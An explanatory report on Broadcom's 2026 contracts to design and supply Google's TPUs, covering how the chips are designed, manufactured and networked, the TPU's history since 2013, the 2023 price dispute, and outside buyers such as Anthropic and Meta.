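# Broadcom's agreement to design and supply Google's TPUs through 2031

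## How a custom AI chip is designed, made and connected

On April 6, 2026, the American chip company Broadcom disclosed two contracts with Google in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to US securities regulators. Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips Google uses to train and run its AI models. Under the Supply Assurance Agreement, Broadcom will supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks "through up to 2031".

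Neither Google, which conceives the TPU, nor Broadcom owns a factory that could make one. Broadcom runs small plants for lasers and radio filters, but other companies make its ordinary silicon chips. Many companies therefore handle a TPU before it is ready to use, and the steps Broadcom controls determine how much Google depends on it.

### What a TPU computes

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. Training builds the model by adjusting the weights, and inference runs the model to answer requests. Both consist largely of multiplying matrices, billions of times.

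For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The top left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. The whole calculation takes eight multiplications and four additions.

A TPU does this on a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply and add. It loads the 5 and 6 into the top two cells and the 7 and 8 into the two below. The numbers of the other matrix enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each clock tick, while running sums move down. At the first tick, the 1 reaches the cell with the 5, which computes 5. At the second, that sum and the 2 both reach the cell with the 7, which computes 5 + 2×7 = 19. Meanwhile, the 1 moves to the cell with the 6 and the 3 takes its place. After four ticks, all four answers have left the bottom of the grid.

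This arrangement reduces memory traffic because the chip fetches each incoming number once and uses it in every cell along the row, twice in this example and 256 times in a grid 256 cells wide. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an early array of 128 by 128 cells that performs 32,768 operations per tick. Ironwood, the 2025 TPU, has four arrays of 256 by 256 cells.

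A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells, was originally designed to draw images. It has many small programmable cores and can do almost any work that splits into parallel pieces. Current GPUs contain matrix units too, so they differ from TPUs in degree. A TPU has two large cores, and Google's software plans in advance when each block of data will move, whereas a conventional processor relies on caches that keep recently used data close by. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a survey, Patel and Singh (2026) call GPUs the flexible default and find that custom chips do better at scale on stable, high-volume work. They cite an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of AI-chip revenue.

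The industry calls a chip built for one purpose or one customer an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), and Broadcom calls its AI versions XPUs. The obvious risk is that AI models will change while the chip is being designed. Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in December 2017, after Google had deployed its second TPU. Fifteen months later Transformers made up 21% of Google's production AI work, and in 2026 they make up 74%. Jouppi and colleagues at Google report that the existing layout handled Transformers without a redesign. They are judging their employer's product, but Google has kept that layout through five generations of training chips, which is decent evidence for their claim.

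### From architecture to finished rack

Google first designs the chip's architecture. Its engineers decide how many arrays and how much memory the chip needs, and how fast it must exchange data with neighbouring chips, based on the models it will run. According to *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google sized the on-chip memory of its newest inference chip to fit the intermediate results that a reasoning model stores while it writes an answer.

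In logic design, engineers turn the plan into code that describes every adder and register. They simulate this code at length before any silicon exists, and software then converts it into a list of logic gates and connections. Broadcom supplies circuit blocks for this stage that it has already designed and proved. According to Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for fiscal 2025, customers can combine their own logic on its platform with processor cores, memory connections and high-speed data links.

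Jon Peddie Research, a consultancy, describes Broadcom as co-developer of the core TPU architecture and says it turns Google's specifications into designs a factory can make. A Taiwanese newspaper report, relayed by TrendForce, describes the same division of work and says a smaller task, the input/output module, goes to MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that joined the programme later. It is hard to tell from public accounts exactly where Google's engineering work ends and Broadcom's begins, and the division may have changed between generations.

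Broadcom does most of the physical design. Its engineers place billions of transistors on the die (the piece of silicon that will become the processor), route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time and that no spot overheats. Once the layout passes these checks, Broadcom sends the files to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory uses the files to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip. An error found after that can require new masks and delay the chip by months.

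Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then prints the dies on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *AI Chip Components* dataset that a wafer from TSMC's 3-nanometre process costs about $20,000. Each wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies. Epoch AI also estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for chips this advanced, so Google would still depend on TSMC if it changed design partners.

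SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. The speed of this memory often matters more than the speed of the arrays that do the multiplication. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. Patel and Singh put the weights of a 70-billion-weight model at 140 gigabytes. Ironwood's HBM delivers 7,300 gigabytes per second, so reading them once takes about 19 milliseconds. One Ironwood chip serving one user could therefore write at most 52 tokens a second, however fast it multiplied. Serving many users together lets them share each reading, but the limit explains why chip designers want so much HBM and why it has run short. The International Energy Agency, cited by Patel and Singh, expects the shortage,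 which began in 2025, to last through at least the end of 2027.

Packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), mounts them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board allows. An Ironwood package holds two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The parts are expensive by this stage, and Epoch AI's cost estimates include packaging failures that scrap both the die and the memory. Capacity is also a problem. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, reports that TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027 and identifies only one credible second source, Intel's EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges inside the base of the package.

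Broadcom has its own packaging technology, though it relies on TSMC's processes. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes a Broadcom platform that also stacks processor dies face to face. One package can hold more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, compared with roughly 2,500 in conventional designs, and up to 12 HBM stacks.

Factories test the dies before packaging and the finished package afterwards. Broadcom outsources most of this testing. According to its annual report, the companies that assemble and test its products include TSMC, Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, Foxconn, Amkor and Siliconware. Google also built a self-test engine into Ironwood's arrays to catch chips that pass the standard tests but still compute wrong answers. It runs during manufacture, in the data center before the chip enters service, and during operation.

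Finally, the chips go into racks, cabinets of equipment with shared power and cooling. An Ironwood rack holds 16 trays with four TPUs each, 8 or 16 trays of host processors that feed data to the TPUs, a network switch, power supplies and backup batteries, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Since the eighth generation of TPUs, the host processor has also been Google's own, an Arm-based chip named Axion. Broadcom can deliver whole racks, and SemiAnalysis expected it to sell some directly to the AI company Anthropic.

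Epoch AI assumes that about ten weeks pass between finishing a wafer and selling the chip, most of them spent on packaging, assembly and test. Getting a chip from design to deployment takes two to three years, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Engineers must therefore start on a TPU for 2029 in 2026 or 2027, and Google would have to choose a different partner for that chip at about the same time.

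### Turnkey supply and customer-owned tooling

Broadcom has traditionally sold TPUs under the turnkey model, in which the design partner orders the wafers, buys the memory, pays for packaging and testing, and sells the customer finished chips. Under customer-owned tooling, the customer controls more of the design, owns the masks (the "tooling") and buys manufacturing directly. It pays the partner for engineering work and for the use of the partner's circuit blocks. These are the usual arrangements, though contracts differ in the details.

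| | Turnkey model | Customer-owned tooling |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders wafers, HBM and packaging | Design partner | Customer |
| Who bears the loss when chips fail in the factory | Design partner | Customer |
| Who holds stock before it goes into use | Design partner, until delivery | Customer |
| What the customer pays the partner for | Finished chips, with a margin on the parts inside | Engineering and licences |
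| What the customer needs in house | Architects and some logic designers | Also physical-design and purchasing teams |

Turnkey supply saves the customer a lot of trouble, but Google "pays a hefty margin" to Broadcom, according to Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, though a much smaller one than Nvidia earns on its systems. The arrangement also makes TPU production harder for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's inventory to estimate how many chips Nvidia has in production, but it can't do the same for Google because outside partners arrange TPU manufacturing.

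According to the summary in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Broadcom's earnings call for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, management expected more expensive memory and a growing share of XPUs to keep putting pressure on gross margin, the percentage of sales left after the direct cost of the goods. So the cost of memory does go through Broadcom's accounts, but it is less clear whether Broadcom loses money on it. Gross margin can fall even if Google pays the whole increase. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and sells for $100, a gross margin of 60%. If memory adds $20 to the cost and Broadcom raises the price by $20, the margin drops to 50% but the profit stays at $60.

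Mixed arrangements are also possible, and Google may be moving toward one. Sina's *谷歌将绕过博通直接采购HBM，降成本需求或将压制内存厂商利润* (2026), a news item from November, reports that Google, which had left design, packaging and memory purchasing to Broadcom as a bundle, is moving to buy the HBM for its TPUs itself. This would remove a large item from Broadcom's bill and shift the risk of memory price changes to Google, but Broadcom would keep its role in the design.

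### Links inside the rack, between racks and between sites

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about the memory of ten Ironwood chips. Training it takes several times that much memory, and far more arithmetic than ten chips could finish in a useful time. Engineers therefore spread the matrices over thousands of chips. Each chip computes its part, and the chips then exchange partial results before the next step can begin, so one slow link can delay them all.

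Every fast link has a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) at each end. Data moves inside a chip along many parallel wires, but the chip's edge has no room for that many. The SerDes at the sending end converts the parallel data into a serial signal, as TechSpot explains, and the one at the far end converts it back. At these speeds even a short copper cable badly distorts the signal, and few companies design receivers that recover it well. Jon Peddie Research singles out SerDes as Broadcom's proprietary contribution to the TPU.

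Inside a rack, 64 TPUs form a cube with four chips along each side. Each chip has six links to its neighbours and its own router, so traffic between TPUs needs no separate switch chip. Copper is the cheapest medium that works over these distances. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts in June 2026 that the company's SerDes drive copper links within racks at 200 and 400 gigabits per second, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

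Links that leave the rack run over optical fibre. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 of these links, for a total of 96, or 1.5 per chip. Each link needs a transceiver to turn electrical signals into light and back. The fibres lead to optical circuit switches, which Google developed for its own data centers. These switches steer the light with tiny mirrors. Forty-eight of them connect 144 Ironwood racks into a superpod of 9,216 chips that work as one computer. If a rack fails, the switches connect a spare in its place. Google can also use each rack as soon as it is ready, whereas its older systems couldn't run until every chip and cable was in place.

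A more conventional network links superpods to one another, using switches that read the address on each packet of data and forward it. NAND Research reports that Google's newest version, Virgo, connects up to 134,000 training chips in one fabric, and that Google's software can combine more than a million into a single training cluster. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several superpods in different data centers at once, and Jouppi and colleagues report that 93% of the running time went into useful progress.

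Broadcom sells parts for most of these layers. These include Ethernet switch and routing chips, network cards that connect a server to the network, transceiver chips for copper and fibre, and optical components, including lasers made in its own plants. The Supply Assurance Agreement concerns networking parts for Google's racks, so Broadcom could earn revenue even from racks whose TPUs another company helped design.

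### Why the industry counts in gigawatts

In the April filing, Broadcom gave the size of a related deal, Anthropic's access to TPUs from 2027, as approximately 3.5 gigawatts rather than as a number of chips. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. AI companies measure computing capacity in power because they often run out of electricity first. SemiAnalysis named power as Google's main bottleneck in late 2025, and Jouppi and colleagues write that designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar of ownership cost. The unit also suits long contracts because a buyer can reserve a site and its power supply years before anyone knows how many chips of a future generation will fit there.

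Patel and colleagues pair Anthropic's order of a million Ironwoods with a build-out of more than one gigawatt. This gives a rough figure of a kilowatt or somewhat more per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would power at most about 3.5 million Ironwoods, but Anthropic will be using later chips, which may draw more.

The gigawatt is a poor measure of computing. Ironwood has nearly six times the peak performance per watt of the training chip before it, so a gigawatt supports very different amounts of computing depending on the year. Companies also often don't specify whether they mean the power that reaches the chips or all the power that enters the building, including what the cooling uses.

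## 2013 to 2024: Google builds its TPUs with Broadcom

### The forecast behind the first TPU

Google began designing its own AI chip because it expected speech recognition to overwhelm its data centers. Its researchers wanted to offer voice features to all its users. In *TPU transformation*, a company history by Gartenberg (2024), Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, recalls calculating that Google would have to double its number of computers if hundreds of millions of people talked to it for three minutes a day. In CNBC's *How Google makes custom chips used to train Apple AI models* (2024), Amin Vahdat, then head of Google's custom cloud chips, also recalls the doubling but gives the figure as 30 seconds a day, evidently because the details have blurred over ten years.

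They also remember different starting dates. Vahdat puts Google's first thoughts of making chips in 2014, and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, also gives 2014 as the start of TPU work (Fortune, 2025). Norman Jouppi, the TPU's lead architect, dates the project to late 2013 in his lecture slides, *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025). Jouppi's date is more credible because a factory was already making the chip in late 2014.

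The design started from the observation that an ordinary processor multiplying matrices spends most of its energy fetching numbers and controlling the work, and little on the arithmetic. To reduce this overhead, Jouppi's team revived the systolic array, a 1970s idea that computer designers had largely forgotten. Jouppi says the array cut the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

The first TPU had a single 256-by-256 array of 65,536 cells. Each cell did one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, so at 700 million ticks a second the array did about 92 trillion operations a second. The chip drew about 40 watts, according to TOP500, a site that covers supercomputers. It saved energy by working with 8-bit whole numbers, which take only 256 different values. That is precise enough to run many trained models but too coarse to train them, so the first TPU did only inference.

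Its weak point was memory bandwidth. The chip could read only 34 gigabytes a second, so to run at full speed it had to perform about 2,700 operations on every byte it fetched. A weight takes up one byte and needs two operations per input, so Google would have had to apply each weight to more than 1,300 inputs before fetching the next.

Google began using the TPU in its data centers in 2015 and announced it in May 2016 (Jouppi, 2016). The engineers had expected to build fewer than 10,000 but built more than 100,000, for search, advertising, speech and AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. Jouppi and colleagues reported that the chip's performance per watt was 30 times that of the GPUs of the time and 80 times that of ordinary processors. Those are Google's own measurements, and the comparison is with GPUs that Nvidia had not yet redesigned for AI.

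### When Broadcom came in

Today's Broadcom had a different name in 2013 or 2014, when Google would have hired it. Avago, a chipmaker, bought the custom-chip designer LSI in 2014, agreed to buy the original Broadcom in 2015, and then took Broadcom's name. *Success in Custom Silicon Accelerators* (2022), a Broadcom presentation to investors, describes the company's custom-chip division as a combination of the Avago, LSI and Agere groups and does not list the original Broadcom.

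The best evidence for when the work began is another investor presentation, in which Broadcom (2024) claimed "10 Years & 10 XPUs" of joint development with an unnamed "Customer #1", on a timeline that begins in 2014. The customer is almost certainly Google, since CNBC reports that no other cloud company made its own AI chip until about three years after Google did. Google had announced only seven data center TPUs by then, including the inference versions, so Broadcom's count of ten probably also includes chips still in development or chips that Google does not call TPUs.

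A 2014 start would fit work by Broadcom's predecessor on either the first TPU or the second, because Google had the first in fabrication by late 2014 and decided at about the same time to build the second. CNBC writes that Google has worked with Broadcom "since the first TPU". SemiAnalysis lists the first TPU among the chips that Google mainly designed itself, with varying amounts of help from Broadcom on the later stages of design. Neither publication cites a document.

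The often-repeated claim that LSI was the original partner is even weaker. One source for it is a reader's comment on Babbage's chip-history newsletter, which argued that Google "would have been working with LSI" in 2013. Babbage promised to add a correction. The reader was inferring this, though it is a sensible guess given where Broadcom's custom-chip division came from.

Broadcom's own dating supports 2014, and it probably worked on the first TPU, though this is unproven. The evidence that it worked on later TPUs is much stronger. By 2022, Broadcom was showing investors the speed of Google's fourth TPU beside a chart of the number of its own AI chips in production, which had grown from three in 2018 to nine.

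### Five generations of training chips

In late 2014, Google's engineers realized that training was the slow part of producing a new model. Jouppi recalls that many people thought a training chip would be too complicated, "so we decided to build a training supercomputer, instead."

To finish quickly, the team invented as little as possible. They started from a conventional processor that handles rows of numbers together and added matrix units. They replaced the ordinary memory with HBM, which raised the reading speed from 34 to 700 gigabytes a second. According to Jouppi, they also gave up the last 10 to 20% of possible optimization because a chip tuned too closely to the models of the day could be obsolete within a year.

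Training required a new number format, Google's BF16, because it adjusts weights by amounts that can be extremely small, and a format with too little range rounds them to zero. The standard 16-bit format uses 5 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 10 for the fraction, which sets the precision. BF16 uses 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. It can represent numbers up to about 3 followed by 38 zeros, compared with about 65,000 for the standard format, but keeps only two or three significant digits. Google's software already stored numbers this way, so engineers could move a model between TPUs and other processors without changing its results.

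The table gives figures from Jouppi and colleagues for the five generations of training chips. Speeds are for BF16 arithmetic. An exaflop here is a billion billion operations a second.

| Chip and year | Peak speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | HBM per chip (GiB) | HBM speed (GB a second) | Chips per supercomputer | Peak speed of the whole (exaflops) | Main changes and their purpose |
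|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2, 2017 | 46 | 16 | 700 | 256 | 0.012 | HBM, BF16 and links between chips, to make training possible |
| TPU v3, 2018 | 123 | 32 | 900 | 1,024 | 0.13 | Twice the matrix units and liquid cooling, for more speed from nearly the same design |
| TPU v4, 2021 | 275 | 32 | 1,200 | 4,096 | 1.1 | A three-dimensional network and optical switches, to link more chips and work around failures |
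| TPU v5p, 2023 | 459 | 96 | 2,765 | 8,960 | 4.1 | Three times the memory and faster links, which suit larger models |
| Ironwood, 2025 | 2,307 (4,614 with 8-bit numbers) | 192 | 7,300 | 9,216 | 21.3 | Two processor dies per package and 8-bit arithmetic, for cheaper and more power-efficient computing |

TPU v3 was a modest revision because most of the team was still getting TPU v2 to work. The engineers rearranged the layout to fit a second matrix unit into each core and doubled the memory. Unlike the whole numbers used by the first TPU, Ironwood's 8-bit format has an exponent, so it covers a wide enough range for training as well as inference.

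The table leaves out several chips that Google built alongside these. TPU v4i was an inference chip, and TPU v5e was a cheaper version of the fifth generation. Trillium, the sixth generation, came out in 2024 and was 4.7 times as fast as v5e. Google promoted it for training, but Jouppi and colleagues class it as an inference chip and omit it from their comparison.

Google also began renting TPUs to cloud customers in early 2018. By 2024 those customers included Anthropic and the image-generation company Midjourney, and Apple had disclosed that it trained its models on TPUs. Ironwood, a later generation, was the first that outside companies bought in large numbers.

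### How much came from the chip and how much from linking chips

Jouppi and colleagues report that the peak speed of a TPU supercomputer rose 3,600-fold in eight years. The newer system links 36 times as many chips, and each Ironwood chip is 100 times as fast as a TPU v2 chip. About half of the gain per chip comes from switching to 8-bit numbers, since Ironwood is 50 times as fast when both chips use BF16, a 16-bit format.

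With BF16 throughout, the gain is about 1,800-fold, and it divides quite differently before and after 2021.

| | Gain in speed per chip | Gain in number of chips | Gain for the whole supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 to TPU v4 | 6.0× | 16× | 96× |
| TPU v4 to Ironwood | 8.4× | 2.25× | 19× |
| TPU v2 to Ironwood | 50× | 36× | 1,800× |

Until 2021, Google got most of its extra speed by connecting more chips. Since then, most has come from faster chips, partly because Ironwood puts two processor dies in one package. An Ironwood supercomputer has 123 times the rated power of the TPU v2 machine and performs about 29 times as many operations per watt when it uses 8-bit numbers.

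These are peak figures, and extra chips only help if they can exchange results fast enough. Google connected its TPU v2 chips in a two-dimensional torus, a grid in which each row and column closes into a loop. Each chip links to four neighbours, and data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. This works well for 256 chips. With 4,096 chips in a 64 by 64 grid, a message might need 64 steps, and only 128 links would connect one half of the machine to the other. For TPU v4, Google switched to a three-dimensional torus of 16 by 16 by 16, with six links per chip. This cuts the longest route to 24 steps and raises the number of links between the halves to 512.

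The three-dimensional network scaled well, at least on Google's own workloads. Jouppi reports that on three quarters of them, about 3,000 TPU v4 chips running together achieved 99% of the speed that perfect scaling would give.

Failures are the other obstacle. One host computer feeds every four TPUs, so an Ironwood supercomputer has 2,304 hosts. If each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, all of them would be working at once only about 10% of the time. Google works around failures with optical circuit switches, introduced with TPU v4, which can join any working racks into one machine. Four 2,048-chip jobs together need 128 of Ironwood's 144 racks, which leaves 16 as spares. Before the switches, a 128-chip job on TPU v3 had to wait until 128 neighbouring chips were free.

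### Why networking became part of the supplier's job

A TPU v2 supercomputer has 512 direct links between chips, while an Ironwood supercomputer has 27,648. Each link connects two TPUs and needs SerDes at both ends. Even TPU v2 had 64 SerDes per chip, each running at 40 gigabits a second. Slow or unreliable SerDes could make a supercomputer perform poorly even if Google designed an excellent matrix unit. Jouppi and colleagues rank custom high-speed links fourth in importance among six early design decisions that proved worthwhile, after systolic arrays, compact number formats and HBM.

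Broadcom was well placed to supply them. In its 2024 presentation, it divided a typical custom AI chip into four parts. The customer owns the architecture of the computing section, and Broadcom turns that section into a physical design. Broadcom also owns the memory interface, the network connections and the package. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, described the TPU similarly to CNBC, saying that "Google brings the compute" and Broadcom does "all the peripheral stuff".

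Broadcom probably overstates its part in the TPU network. It claims credit for both the architecture and the construction of the network connections, but the claim comes from a general slide about its custom chips. Google's engineers describe the torus, the router on each TPU and the optical switches as their own work. Most likely, Google decided how the chips should connect and Broadcom built the circuits that carry the data.

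Those circuits are expensive to develop, but Broadcom can spread the cost over more products than Google can. It uses the same SerDes in its network switches, network cards and optical components as in its customers' AI chips. In 2022 it had about 60 custom chips in development at any one time, whereas Google brings out a new TPU every year or two. In early 2024 Broadcom told investors that it was already paying for circuit and packaging work on chips whose architecture the customer wouldn't start to define until 2026 or later. A company that wanted to replace Broadcom would need to have made similar investments years in advance.

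### The 2023 dispute over price

By 2023 Google was clearly the main customer of Broadcom's AI business. J.P. Morgan analysts estimated that Google might bring Broadcom $3 billion in revenue that year, according to Reuters' *Google expects no change in its relationship with AI chip supplier Broadcom* (2023). By Broadcom's own figures, AI sales were about 15% of its $28 billion in chip revenue, or $4.2 billion. The J.P. Morgan estimate and Broadcom's figure may not cover exactly the same months or products. Google's business was enough to make Broadcom the second-largest AI chip company by revenue, behind Nvidia, according to *Broadcom's Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, August 2023).

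Three weeks later, on September 21, The Information's *To Reduce AI Costs, Google Wants to Ditch Broadcom* (2023) reported that Google's executives had set a goal of dropping Broadcom after a standoff of several months over the price of TPUs. According to its source, one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the effort, the executives had discussed dropping Broadcom as early as 2027. Google would then design the whole chip itself, possibly saving billions of dollars a year.

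That saving only makes sense if Google expected to buy far more TPUs. Broadcom's estimated $3 billion in revenue for 2023 had to cover wafers, memory and packaging, which Google would still have needed to buy, so Google could not have saved billions at that volume. A chip takes two to three years to design and deploy, so Google would have had to commit in 2024 or 2025 to an in-house TPU for 2027. That made 2023 a natural time to consider one and a good time to press Broadcom on price.

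Broadcom's shares fell by as much as 4.3% that day, then recovered part of the loss after Google replied. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Broadcom had been "an excellent partner" and that "we see no change in our engagement." In a second statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Broadcom Falls on Report of Google Weighing AI Chip Replacement* (2023), Google said it was working productively with Broadcom "and multiple other suppliers for the long term". Google did not deny in either statement that executives had discussed leaving Broadcom.

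Since 2022, Google had been working to replace Broadcom with Marvell, another chip designer, as supplier of the chips that connect servers to network switches. The Next Web (2026) links expected savings of billions to a Marvell project codenamed Granite Redux. The Information instead attributes those savings to Google designing its TPUs in-house, a much larger change than buying a network chip from another supplier.

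In the short term, Google bought more from Broadcom. J.P. Morgan's analysts said in May 2023 that Google had already chosen Broadcom for its sixth-generation TPU. In March 2024, Broadcom showed investors a schedule in which Customer #1 had one chip in production, another in development and a third in the architecture phase for 2026 and beyond. The research firm Omdia estimated that Google would receive up to $6 billion worth of TPUs in 2024 (Fowle, 2024). That is twice J.P. Morgan's figure for 2023, although Omdia estimated the value of TPU shipments and J.P. Morgan estimated Broadcom's revenue.

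The Next Web concludes that Google gave up on dropping Broadcom entirely and chose to divide the work among several suppliers. That fits the April 2026 contracts, which cover the years in which Google would have been building TPUs without Broadcom, though Google has never confirmed that it planned to drop the company. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether Google ever got the lower price it wanted.

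## 2025 to March 2026: outside buyers and a second design partner

Google still used most of its TPUs itself in 2023, when it argued with Broadcom over price. That had begun to change in 2022, when Google's cloud division won control of the group that sells TPUs, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* (2025). The division then had far more chips to rent out, and in 2025 Google also began selling TPUs for customers to install in their own data centers. Google needed more chips from Broadcom to supply these outside customers. But in March 2025 The Information reported that Google was bringing in a second design partner, MediaTek, which could take some of Broadcom's work.

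### Anthropic's million TPUs

On October 23, 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced plans to use up to one million TPUs. Google Cloud (2025) valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic had used Google's cloud since 2023 and said it was buying more because of the TPU's price-performance, its efficiency and Anthropic's own experience with the chips. Anthropic also said it would keep using Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Amazon was still its "primary training partner and cloud provider".

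Anthropic was also buying TPUs from Broadcom. On December 11, seven weeks after the October announcement, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named it as the buyer behind two orders, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The first, for $10 billion of Ironwood racks, came in Broadcom's third fiscal quarter, before the announcement. The second, for $11 billion, came in the fourth quarter, for delivery in late 2026. Together they were worth slightly more than Broadcom's $20 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2025.

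Tan called this a "system sale", in which Broadcom takes responsibility for the whole rack, including parts it buys from others. The racks probably count toward Anthropic's million chips, but neither announcement gives the split between chips Anthropic buys and chips it rents. Tan didn't explain what Google earns when Broadcom sells a chip Google designed.

An analyst asked Tan whether TPU sales would take business from the other custom chips Broadcom helps design. Tan replied that TPU buyers would otherwise mostly have bought GPUs, because a company can switch from GPUs to TPUs fairly quickly but needs years to develop its own chip. He had an obvious interest in telling investors this, but a company short of computing capacity for 2026 could not have started a custom chip in 2025 and had it ready in time.

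### Meta's talks and the reaction to them

In late November 2025, The Information reported that Meta was discussing spending billions of dollars on TPUs for its own data centers from 2027 and renting others from Google Cloud as early as 2026 (Reuters, *Meta in talks to spend billions on Google's chips, The Information reports*). Google was also pitching its chips to several major financial institutions, according to Fortune (2025).

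Nvidia's shares closed 2.6% lower on November 25, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia shares drop on report Meta may buy AI chips from Google* (2025). Google's parent company, Alphabet, was close to being worth $4 trillion for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Google AI Chip Rivalry Escalates on Report of Meta Talks* (2025). The Meta report can't explain all of Alphabet's rise, since its shares had already been rising for months and Google had just released a well-reviewed model, Gemini 3.

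Nvidia responded publicly the same day. It wrote that it was "delighted by Google's success", that it still supplied Google, and that it was "a generation ahead of the industry". In a fuller statement printed by Wccftech, Nvidia also claimed that its chips offer more performance and versatility than ASICs, which it described as designed for specific AI frameworks or functions. The statement included no measurements to support the performance claim. The versatility claim was stronger, because most AI developers could not easily move their software to TPUs. A Google spokesman told CNBC that demand was accelerating for both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to Windows Central.

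On February 26, 2026, The Information reported that Meta had signed a multi-year deal worth billions of dollars to rent TPUs for developing new models, according to The Manila Times' *Meta signs multi-billion-dollar deal to rent Google AI chips* (2026). Both companies declined to comment. That same week, the chipmaker AMD said it would sell Meta up to $60 billion of AI chips, and Meta had also announced a large purchase from Nvidia that month. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs* reported that Meta was still considering buying TPUs outright for 2027, and that Google Cloud executives hoped TPU sales would reach up to 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue. With Nvidia's revenue at roughly $200 billion, that would be up to $20 billion a year.

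Meta's later deals have also been for rented chips. Bloomberg reported on December 2, 2026 that Meta was close to leasing 375 megawatts of TPUs for five years from Crux AI, a cloud company that Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone set up, according to IT之家's *消息称Meta接近达成数百亿美元协议，拟从Crux AI租赁谷歌TPU* (2026). Ironwood uses roughly a kilowatt or somewhat more per chip, and at that rate 375 megawatts would power at most about 375,000 chips. Crux hopes to rent out 500 megawatts in 2027, so the lease is equal to three quarters of that target. Meta was also negotiating a separate deal with Google Cloud, and each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars. Neither was final, as *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) also noted.

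### Making TPUs run PyTorch

Unlike Anthropic, most potential customers did not already know how to program TPUs. They write their models in PyTorch, a free software library that Meta created. Nvidia's engineers have spent years making PyTorch run fast on Nvidia GPUs through CUDA, the company's programming software. Google's engineers mostly use another library, JAX, and a compiler, XLA, that translates their programs into instructions for the TPU. Customers told Google that having to switch to JAX made TPUs harder to adopt, according to Reuters' sources.

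The difficulty is that PyTorch and XLA run programs differently. PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, carrying out each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Developers like this because they can check every intermediate result. XLA works best when it has the whole program and can plan the calculation in advance. In 2020, Google released PyTorch/XLA, a version of PyTorch for TPUs that collected operations and compiled them together. According to Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, developers using it had to mark in their code which parts to compile, compiling was slow, and eager mode didn't work at all.

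In mid-2025 Google began a replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta's PyTorch team. It was meant to let developers move a program from an Nvidia chip to a TPU by changing the word "cuda" to "tpu". Reuters reported that Meta wanted to run its models more cheaply and to depend less on Nvidia, which would give it more negotiating power. Meta could benefit from better TPU software even if it bought few TPUs, because Nvidia would know that Meta could switch.

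Google's engineers published their first technical account, *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), on April 7, 2026, the day after Broadcom disclosed its contracts. It describes a mode that combines operations while the program is running. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, adds a number to each entry and then sets the negative entries to zero. If the chip does these one at a time, it may have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. Combining them lets the chip keep the intermediate results close to the arrays and write only the final answer. Basile and colleagues report that this mode is 50% to more than 100% faster than running the operations separately.

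A program can run on a TPU without running efficiently. Many PyTorch models divide part of their work into blocks 64 numbers wide, but current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. A block of 64 would fill only a quarter of the width of an Ironwood array. Developers may have to redesign parts of the model to get full speed, which is the kind of engineering work TorchTPU was supposed to save them.

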